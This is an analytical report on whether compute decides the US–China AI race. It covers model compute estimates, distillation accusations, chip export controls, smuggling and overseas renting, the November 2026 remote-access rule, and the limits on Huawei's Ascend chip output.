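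DeepSeek was still short of chips despite its efficiency. When it released V4, it admitted that it had too few to offer the larger version, V4 Pro, to most customers. Liang later told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he counted as equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham considers this ratio fair for running models, but estimates that for training, one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips.

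DeepSeek got much better performance from V4 without redesigning it. At the end of July, it released a new version of V4 Flash, the smaller V4 model, with the same architecture and size but more training after pretraining. Epoch AI scores it at 154.4, about five points above the April version of V4 Pro.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is sparser still. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, divided mostly among 896 "experts", and runs each token through 16 of them, so it uses only 104 billion parameters per token. Moonshot has not said how much text it trained K3 on. Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the amount another Chinese company used for a similar model, which would put pretraining at a little over 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about a third of Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. K3, which came eleven months later, scored seven points higher than GPT-5.

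*Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reports that K3 revived the argument that clever design weakens the case for America's enormous spending on data centres. But American models also improved a great deal in those eleven months, and K3 was still some months behind them. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between America and China may actually be widening.

### Learning from a rival's model

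Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, helps followers much more than leaders. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held another 28.8 million conversations in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations against Chinese developers, and the White House did so in April. Anthropic's evidence comes from its own records. The three companies Anthropic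 accused in February had not publicly responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

Distillation takes surprisingly little data. Ho estimates that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to pass much of its reasoning ability to an existing model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The size of the model being trained matters more than the amount of data. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%.

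Ho tentatively guesses that distillation saves a developer several-fold, but less than tenfold, in compute across a broad range of abilities. If it saves three- to fivefold and effective compute grows 12-fold a year, distillation is equivalent to five to eight months of progress. Without it, the Chinese lag might then be about twice as long. This is a rough upper estimate because it assumes that Chinese developers got the full benefit for their best models and that American developers got none from distilling their own models.

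A developer that relies on distillation can't start until it has access to the better model. It then needs time to collect that model's answers and train on them, while the leader keeps advancing. The leader can lengthen the wait by keeping its best model to itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading developer jumps ahead with a new kind of training, and the others work out what it did and catch up.

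A developer can use distillation to catch up with the original model with relatively little compute, and may then overtake it through its own reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers whether or not that model could have found them. But the developer needs its own compute and training tasks for reinforcement learning, so a shortage of chips again limits its progress at that stage.

American developers and the US government both moved against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, in late 2026. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November that Chinese developers were losing access to American models just as new rules tightened their access to chips. A developer that can no longer collect answers from American models should see the effect in the next model it trains, perhaps within months. One that cannot get new chips still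 has its old ones, and falls behind more gradually as others expand. A sudden drop in the quality of new Chinese models in early 2027 would therefore suggest that the loss of distillation was the cause, while a slow decline over the following year or two would suggest a shortage of chips.

### Compute and rank among American developers

If chips decide who leads, American developers with more chips should have better models. American developers have similar access to talent and chips, and none faces export controls. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five of them used at the end of 2025 with their best ECI scores by mid-August 2026.

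| Developer | Compute used (million H100e) | Best ECI score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 161.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 157.1 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 162.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 155.2 | Muse Spark 1.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 156.2 | Grok 4.6 |

The two orders agree only loosely. If the scores were shuffled at random, they would match the order of compute at least this well about one time in six. The match improved a little in September, when OpenAI regained first place with GPT-6 Astra scoring 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 164. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, so some of the differences are too small to trust. Google's score comes from its smaller Flash line, and Google DeepMind's compute could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100e.

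Meta is the clearest exception. It had more than four-fifths as much compute as Anthropic but scored seven points lower, about six months of progress at the recent rate. Chinese developers are also about six months behind, with a seventh of America's chips. Moonshot's K3 scored 157.3, higher than any Meta model. Meta reorganised its AI research in 2025 and may not have had time to make good use of its chips.

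Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on rented computing in both 2024 and 2025, yet Anthropic's models kept up. Good methods, or good choices about what to work on, can evidently make up for having half as much compute.

Even so, Anthropic has been buying compute as fast as it can. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In the spring of 2026, with customers waiting, it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, which had chips to spare. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, roughly half of what SpaceXAI had been using at the end of 2025. A company with good models can attract the money to get more chips, so some of the match between compute and rank exists because success leads to more compute.

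The comparison is also a weak test, because the largest of the five had less than three times as much compute as the smallest. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, that difference equals only five months of progress, and one good or bad research decision could outweigh it. Larger differences in compute show up more clearly in model performance. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu AI and MiniMax together. By August 2026, their best models were 10 and 15 points behind Anthropic's, or roughly 9 and 13 months of progress.

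## Whether a country can be kept from using advanced chips

Chinese developers have kept using American chips during four years of US restrictions on their sale. They bought versions that met the limits, paid smugglers for better ones and rented others in foreign data centres. Smuggled chips probably made up about a third of the compute in China at the end of 2025, and foreign data centres supplied about 30% of the compute available to Chinese companies in late 2026. The controls have made chips scarcer and more expensive in China without cutting off the supply. In November 2026 the US government moved to restrict renting as well, so 2027 may show what happens when Chinese developers suddenly lose access to chips.

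### Four years of American controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced the first broad restrictions on AI chips on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800 for China, which had slower links than its A100 and H100 but did AI arithmetic just as fast. BIS later judged that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a CSIS paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says BIS had put too much weight on link speed and underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

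In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the rule's test of link speed and made total processing performance (TPP) the main measure. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, compared with the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under that limit. It has about 15% of the H100's rated speed but fast memory, so it is much better at inference than at training.

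The 2023 rule did nothing about chips already in China. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) notes that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the rule. Controls on new sales therefore take a year or two to have their full effect.

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a much wider rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips worldwide, and for the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Chipmakers and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*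 (2026), but BIS did not formally withdraw most of it until November 2026.

The Trump administration also changed its mind about the H20. It began to require licences in April 2025 but let sales resume in July, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended selling China Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has the same rated speed as the H100 and more memory. The terms, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, capped shipments to China at half of what American customers received and required buyers to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

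AI Frontiers calculates that this cap could have allowed sales of up to two million H200s. If each H200 is counted as equal in speed to an H100, that many would have roughly doubled the compute in China at the end of 2025. The policy differed sharply from that of 2022, when Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the aim was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, but their government did not want them to have so many. It had already restricted imports of the H20 after the United States lifted its own export ban. Kok and colleagues cite a November 2026 Reuters report that the Chinese government was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

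Those 600,000 chips are equivalent to nearly all the compute that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's central estimate. The refusal is hard to reconcile with the view that compute decides the race, since Chinese officials must know that their developers are short of it. They may expect the race to last long enough for a domestic chip industry to matter more than a few months' progress in models. The companies that have to compete now wanted to buy the chips.

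### What Chinese companies bought and smuggled

China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the American ban, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Because the H20 is slow at arithmetic, these chips provided only about 220,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of compute. All the compute that China had bought legally or made for itself by the end of 2025 came to roughly 1.2 million H100e.

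Nobody records smuggled chips, so Epoch AI estimated their number in two ways. The first was to add up the chips that left the legal supply chain, using cases in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025. The total was equivalent to almost 300,000 Nvidia H100s, and nearly nine-tenths of it came from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

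Epoch AI lowered this total because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. It also raised the total because journalists and prosecutors presumably notice only some of the smuggling. It guesses that they notice about a quarter, based partly on research on the detection of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. After both adjustments, its median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

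The other method uses evidence from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters have found dozens of resellers and learned roughly how many chips some of them handle. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 resellers, each selling 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds chips that buyers obtained without a reseller. This gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025.

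Combining the two methods gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the compute in China at the bottom of that range, a third at the median and well over half at the top.

A ChinaTalk analyst earlier estimated 452,000 H100e, which is fairly close to Epoch AI's estimate. But the agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because both drew on the same CNAS model of smuggling in 2024.

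Customs records are a more independent check. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports a Bloomberg interview with a researcher who said that Malaysia's server exports to China had risen by several billion dollars after the United States barred direct chip sales. The servers were so expensive that they were almost certainly for AI. The researcher also estimated that Chinese chips, legally imported foreign chips and smuggled chips each make up about a third of China's domestic compute. This matches Epoch AI's median, but the researcher cited shares of world compute so close to Epoch AI's that this may not be a separate estimate.

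Nanos and colleagues cite a mismatch in trade statistics to support SemiAnalysis's higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted chips. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Taiwan records where it sends a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia on its way to China appears as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's records.

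Some of those servers are ordinary machines that anyone may sell to China. But the ones from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI may disagree less about the total than it seems. At the end of 2025 the world's AI data centres held about 580,000 H100e per gigawatt. At that rate, SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts would be about 870,000 H100e, well within Epoch AI's range. The figure would be higher if many of the chips were recent, since newer chips do more computation per watt. SemiAnalysis's count may also include almost a year more of smuggling than Epoch AI's.

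They disagree more about the trend. The researcher on Bloomberg said smuggling seemed to peak between late 2024 and mid-2025, though smugglers might have become better at hiding it. Nanos and colleagues found that the average price of servers entering China through these countries rose sharply in 2026, which suggests that more of them were AI servers. If the researcher is right, enforcement may be working. SemiAnalysis keeps much of its evidence for paying subscribers, so outsiders can't easily tell which account is better.

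Export controls make chips more expensive even when smuggling is widespread. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, a developer gets only half to two-thirds as much compute for its money, and Chinese developers already have far less money than American ones.

### What they rented abroad

Renting is harder to measure than smuggling because the chips never enter China, so it doesn't appear in customs records or in the Chinese chip market. Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that foreign data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese companies would have access to about one million H100e abroad at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. Kok and colleagues report both the estimate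 and the projection. If the 30% share and the 2026 projection are both right, Chinese companies had about 3.3 million H100e in total in late 2026.

Renting was becoming more important before the new rule. The projection from that time was that rented compute would grow 2.8-fold in a year, a little faster than world chip sales have been growing.

Renting chips also weakens the case that Kimi K3 shows clever design can make up for a chip shortage. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in the model's development. Moonshot used its compute very efficiently, but some of that compute came from the American chips that the controls were supposed to deny it.

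### The rule of November 2026

Renting was legal because BIS did not count selling computing time as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS confirmed in 2014. A Chinese company needed a licence to have advanced chips delivered to its own data centre in another country, but it could rent the same chips from a local company there. BIS repeated the licence requirement in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

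The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely ends this. Anyone who ships advanced American AI chips to a data centre abroad, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies anywhere outside the United States, and also when the owner of a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived.

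A large amount means more than 12 million TPP, counted across all the sites that an operator runs as one system. That equals 750 H100s, at 16,000 TPP each. A developer that rented that many and ran them at 40% of their rated speed would need about 13 months to do the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Cunningham estimates for Kimi K3's pretraining. The limit therefore makes it impractical to train a frontier model this way, but it allows plenty of small experiments, which Barnett estimates are enough to develop many new methods.

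The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted from there to China. The rule exempts American companies and their subsidiaries if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one.

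Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future chips, but the rule doesn't require anyone to return chips they already have.

BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the size of the limit and how BIS adds up linked sites. Nobody yet knows how many licences BIS will grant, and it is unusually unclear who will decide, because BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before.

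The largest gap is in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad, since the chips never leave the country. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let BIS regulate remote access directly. The bill had not become law by early December.

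### The first weeks

Chinese companies began warning of delays before the rule took effect. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that with less compute, a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Alibaba also expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028 and plans to train its next model on Chinese chips, according to EconoTimes.

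Developers without large data centres of their own may suffer more. Moonshot has been releasing a major model about every six months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its foreign compute. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027 instead of around January. Zhipu AI (Z.AI) had planned to release GLM-5.5, its model of about three trillion parameters, in November. It later hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond.

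Suppliers reacted at least as quickly. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries named in the rule, according to a Korean news report that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers the customers had already ordered. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. These reactions probably go further than the rule requires, because suppliers and banks don't yet know what BIS will allow. Some deliveries may resume once BIS starts granting licences.

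Prices also moved as one would expect if Chinese buyers had lost access to chips abroad. The cost of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index cited in The Business Times. Inside China, prices for restricted chips have risen. The 7% fall is small and could have other causes, but prices are useful evidence because companies don't set them to manage their public image.

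### Why the test is not clean

American developers were making distillation harder at the same time, which matters most for Zhipu AI. The company missed its November date too early for the chip rule, which took effect on the 19th, to be the main reason, although some people have attributed the delay to it. One of the unnamed sources cited in The Business Times partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The chip rule still threatens the company's new date.

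Executives explaining a late model or slower growth to investors would also rather blame Washington than their own mistakes. But admitting to a chip shortage can frighten investors too, and Tencent and Alibaba openly admitted to one. The claims about Moonshot and Zhipu AI are forecasts from unnamed people.

Models released in the next few months will be little evidence of whether the rule works. A strong Chinese model in January 2027, for example, would not show that it had failed. Before the rule appeared, developers had already trained or started training some of these models, and Chinese companies had rushed to secure foreign capacity. Existing foreign data centres also have until February to get licences.

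The rule might not have a measurable effect on the national lag. If Chinese companies lost all their rented compute at once, they would have 30% less compute. By the formula t = ln(R) / ln(g), that would add less than two months to the lag if effective compute grows 12-fold a year. The effect would grow through 2027, because Chinese companies would also lose the foreign capacity they had expected to add. By the end of that year, the rule might add two to four months in total, depending on how fast compute grows inside China. Published estimates of the lag for a single model can differ by that much.

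The effect should be much easier to see in a company that depends on rented compute. By the same formula, a developer that lost three-quarters of its compute would fall back almost seven months. Benjamin Ho, a Maybank analyst cited by Kok and colleagues, expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to be the most vulnerable, because they would have to rent from rivals. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba invested early in data centres inside China.

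Comparing the start-ups with Alibaba and Tencent would therefore be more informative than comparing China with the United States. Safeguards against distillation should affect both groups, since Anthropic has accused Moonshot, MiniMax and people linked to Alibaba of distilling its models. If the start-ups fall behind Alibaba and Tencent in 2027, the difference is more likely to come from chips. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the large companies also rent chips abroad and the start-ups may have relied more on distillation.

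By the middle of 2027, the two views of chips predict different results:

| What to look at | If chips set the pace | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot and Zhipu AI | Their next large models come many months late, or improve little on the last ones | They keep to their earlier rate of improvement after a short delay |
| Start-ups compared with Alibaba and Tencent | The start-ups lose ground | The order changes little, or changes for reasons unrelated to data centres |
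| Alibaba's model trained on Chinese chips | It arrives late or trails models trained on Nvidia chips | It matches them at a similar date |
| Price of compute in China and abroad | The gap widens as developers compete for what is left | The gap stays small because developers manage with less |

These predictions assume that the rule reduces the supply. If BIS grants many licences, or smuggling grows to replace renting, a good Chinese model would not be evidence either way on whether chips matter. The price gap would be the best sign of this, because it should shrink if many chips are getting through.

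Release dates alone could also mislead. A developer with fewer chips can train for longer and release a better model later, or release a small improvement on time. Zhipu AI did the latter on 23 November with GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. A better measure would compare the capability of each company's best model on a fixed date, such as 1 July 2027, with the level expected from that company's earlier trend.

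## Whether China can make enough AI chips of its own

Chinese companies can design useful AI chips and train large models on them, but they can't make nearly enough. Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that China produces, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. If American controls end smuggling and renting, the growth of Chinese AI will depend largely on how fast Huawei's output can rise relative to Nvidia's.

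### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei trails Nvidia in both the number of chips it makes and the speed of each one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, averaging about 0.59 H100 equivalents (H100e) each, for a total of 880,000 H100e. It estimates that Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips averaging 3.9 H100e, for a total of 23 million. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips, each nearly seven times as fast, for about 26 times Huawei's total output. At the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's output is 6% of Nvidia's.

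The supply of memory determines which chips Huawei can make:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Cheaper, slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The two versions of the Ascend 950, the 950PR and the 950DT, have the same processor. The 950PR's slower memory is fast enough for reading a prompt. To write the answer, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again and again, so Huawei saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT.

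Chips with foreign memory provide about two-fifths of Huawei's computing power for the year, after adjusting for the chips' different speeds. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026.

### Transistor density and yield

The United States has kept China from buying ASML's EUV machines, and Dutch controls also restrict some of the older DUV machines, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, produces finer features with DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error. SMIC still fits only half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and its next process should raise that density by only about 20%. Epoch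 AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead until at least 2030.

Huawei avoided this limit for a while by getting TSMC to make its chips. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire, and a teardown found TSMC dies in the 910C. The 950 depends much more on SMIC. It has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, instead of two of about 665, and a lower rated performance than its predecessor.

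This casts doubt on an earlier trend that seemed to favour China. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that the gap in speed between the best Chinese and Western chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. The Chinese chip in that comparison was the 910C. For 4-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI puts the gap at about sevenfold in 2026 and 17.5-fold in 2027.

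Huawei probably made the dies smaller to get more working chips from each wafer. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, only 18% of dies the size of the 910C's would work, compared with 35% of dies the size of the 950's. The yield would be 12% for an 800-square-millimetre die, which is close to the largest a lithography machine can print.

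Nobody outside the companies knows the true yields. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites reports of 5% to 20% for Ascend chips and puts Nvidia's at 60% to 80%. Blablová and Rahman cite figures of under 50% for SMIC and 90% for TSMC.

### Why memory runs short first

CXMT is only starting to make HBM. SemiAnalysis expects it to increase the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and a smaller share after that, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

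Epoch AI then asks how much Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. It multiplies Nvidia's advantage in usable memory by its advantage in the compute it gets from each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |

The 2026 ratio is much larger than 26 because it leaves out every Huawei chip with foreign or slower memory. By 2028, CXMT will have closed most of the memory gap, but Nvidia's newer chips will do far more with each gigabyte. Huawei would produce the equivalent of about a million H100s that year, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Memory is the tighter limit at first, but Huawei's weaker processors matter more as memory becomes easier to get.

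The 1% figure may be too low if Huawei keeps making chips like the 950PR, which provide over 40% of its computing power in 2026. Its published plans suggest that it won't, but a severe shortage of HBM could change those plans. Smuggled HBM would also raise its output, but even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

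Recent reports suggest that Epoch AI may have expected too much of CXMT in 2026. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT was still testing HBM3 and was unlikely to mass-produce it that year. The Investor reports that CXMT has begun making small quantities of a newer version, HBM3E, but has low yields and remains an estimated three to five years behind the leaders. In late November, Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping some without saying who made it.

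If Huawei got no Chinese HBM in 2026, its total would fall only to about 760,000 H100e, or 3.3% of Nvidia's. A delay would matter much more by 2028, because the foreign stockpile would be gone.

Memory makers also need finer patterns as they improve their chips. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* argues that CXMT can probably use DUV to reach a generation called 1β, as the American company Micron did. Going further without EUV machines would be extremely difficult.

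### Packaging and software

Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next manufacturing process adds little performance, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. A fault in a large package can waste several good dies and expensive memory stacks, so the packaging plant also needs high yields. China has decades of experience in ordinary packaging, but TSMC is also moving to larger packages, with two and a half times as much silicon in 2028 as in 2026.

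Huawei's software is another weakness. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports Huawei's own count of its chips' monthly active developers as 5,270, which is very few for a rival to Nvidia's CUDA.

Software may still be the easiest of these problems to solve, because it doesn't require foreign machines. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have a strong reason to fix the faults in Huawei's tools, and they often publish their work. Those fixes would make Huawei's chips more useful, but they wouldn't increase the number of chips.

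### Joining chips together and stacking them

Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips with fast links, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and its new SuperPoD joins up to 8,192. The company says it has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, but it doesn't say how large they were.

In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei managed that in a system of 384 chips but can't in one of 8,192. The larger system has 64 chips in each rack and 1,024 in each pod, and data moving between pods passes through shared links that can become congested, so the system works best when software keeps most communication among neighbouring chips.

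A large system is especially useful for mixture-of-experts models because Huawei can spread the experts across many chips, so each chip has less to store and compute. But a SuperPoD needs over 8,000 chips to match the rated speed of about 4,100 H100s, and linking chips doesn't increase the supply of them.

CloudMatrix does only about two-fifths as much computation per watt as the best Nvidia servers, according to IFP, but China's plentiful electricity makes that easier to accept. Plentiful electricity may matter less for newer Chinese chips, since Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as Nvidia's GB300.

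In the longer run, Huawei hopes to get around SMIC's limits by stacking one layer of transistors on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It says partial stacking made its 2026 phone chip 54% denser. By 2031, it aims to match the density of a process far more advanced than SMIC's current one.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are bigger and hotter. In Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1% of two-layer stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei doesn't plan to stack the logic in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia is expected to do so in 2028, with layers that are already much denser than Huawei's.

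### State money and domestic machines

The Chinese state can pay for factories that private investors would consider too risky. The city government of Hefei provided 80% of the first 18 billion yuan invested in CXMT and supported it through years of losses, according to Sinolytics' *Chinese memory chips*. CXMT raised another $8.6 billion when it listed its shares in July 2026.

China's import restrictions also guarantee that Huawei has customers at home. IFP expected the restrictions to be temporary because Huawei could not meet demand, but the Chinese government was still limiting imports of Nvidia's H200s in November 2026.

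The state-owned company Aishengna plans to build about 20 immersion DUV machines in 2027, up from five in 2026. The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. Their greatest value may be as a backup if China loses access to ASML's machines and servicing. A bill in Congress would stop ASML from selling machines to SMIC and CXMT or servicing the ones those companies already have, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines* (2026).

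EUV is much further off. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype of an EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production, and the light source is only one part of the machine. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a practical EUV machine within a decade. The experts it names are South Korean, and South Korean chipmakers compete with China's, but their estimate fits the forecast by Low, Turner and Dean.

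### What developers have done with Chinese chips

Until recently, Chinese developers rarely trained models on Chinese chips. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models they studied, released between 2017 and 2024, had used Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. Zhipu AI made a similar claim in January 2026 for its image generator, GLM-Image.

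The most ambitious claim comes from the food delivery company Meituan, which says it trained LongCat 2.0, a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. To check whether this was possible, Cunningham estimated how long the training would take. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters for each token and learned from 35 trillion tokens, which takes about 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 910B chips running at 30% of their rated speed would need about 33 days, allowing for interruptions.

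Cunningham concludes that the claim is plausible. Meituan didn't say which chips it used, how long the training took or how often machines failed. It did say the chips had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950. LongCat performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models.

Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but this could have been the later stages, which mostly involve running the model. Cunningham thinks 16,000 Ascend chips could handle those stages and serve DeepSeek's customers. He estimates that 50,000 of the newer Ascend 950DTs could pretrain a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of Nvidia GB300s.

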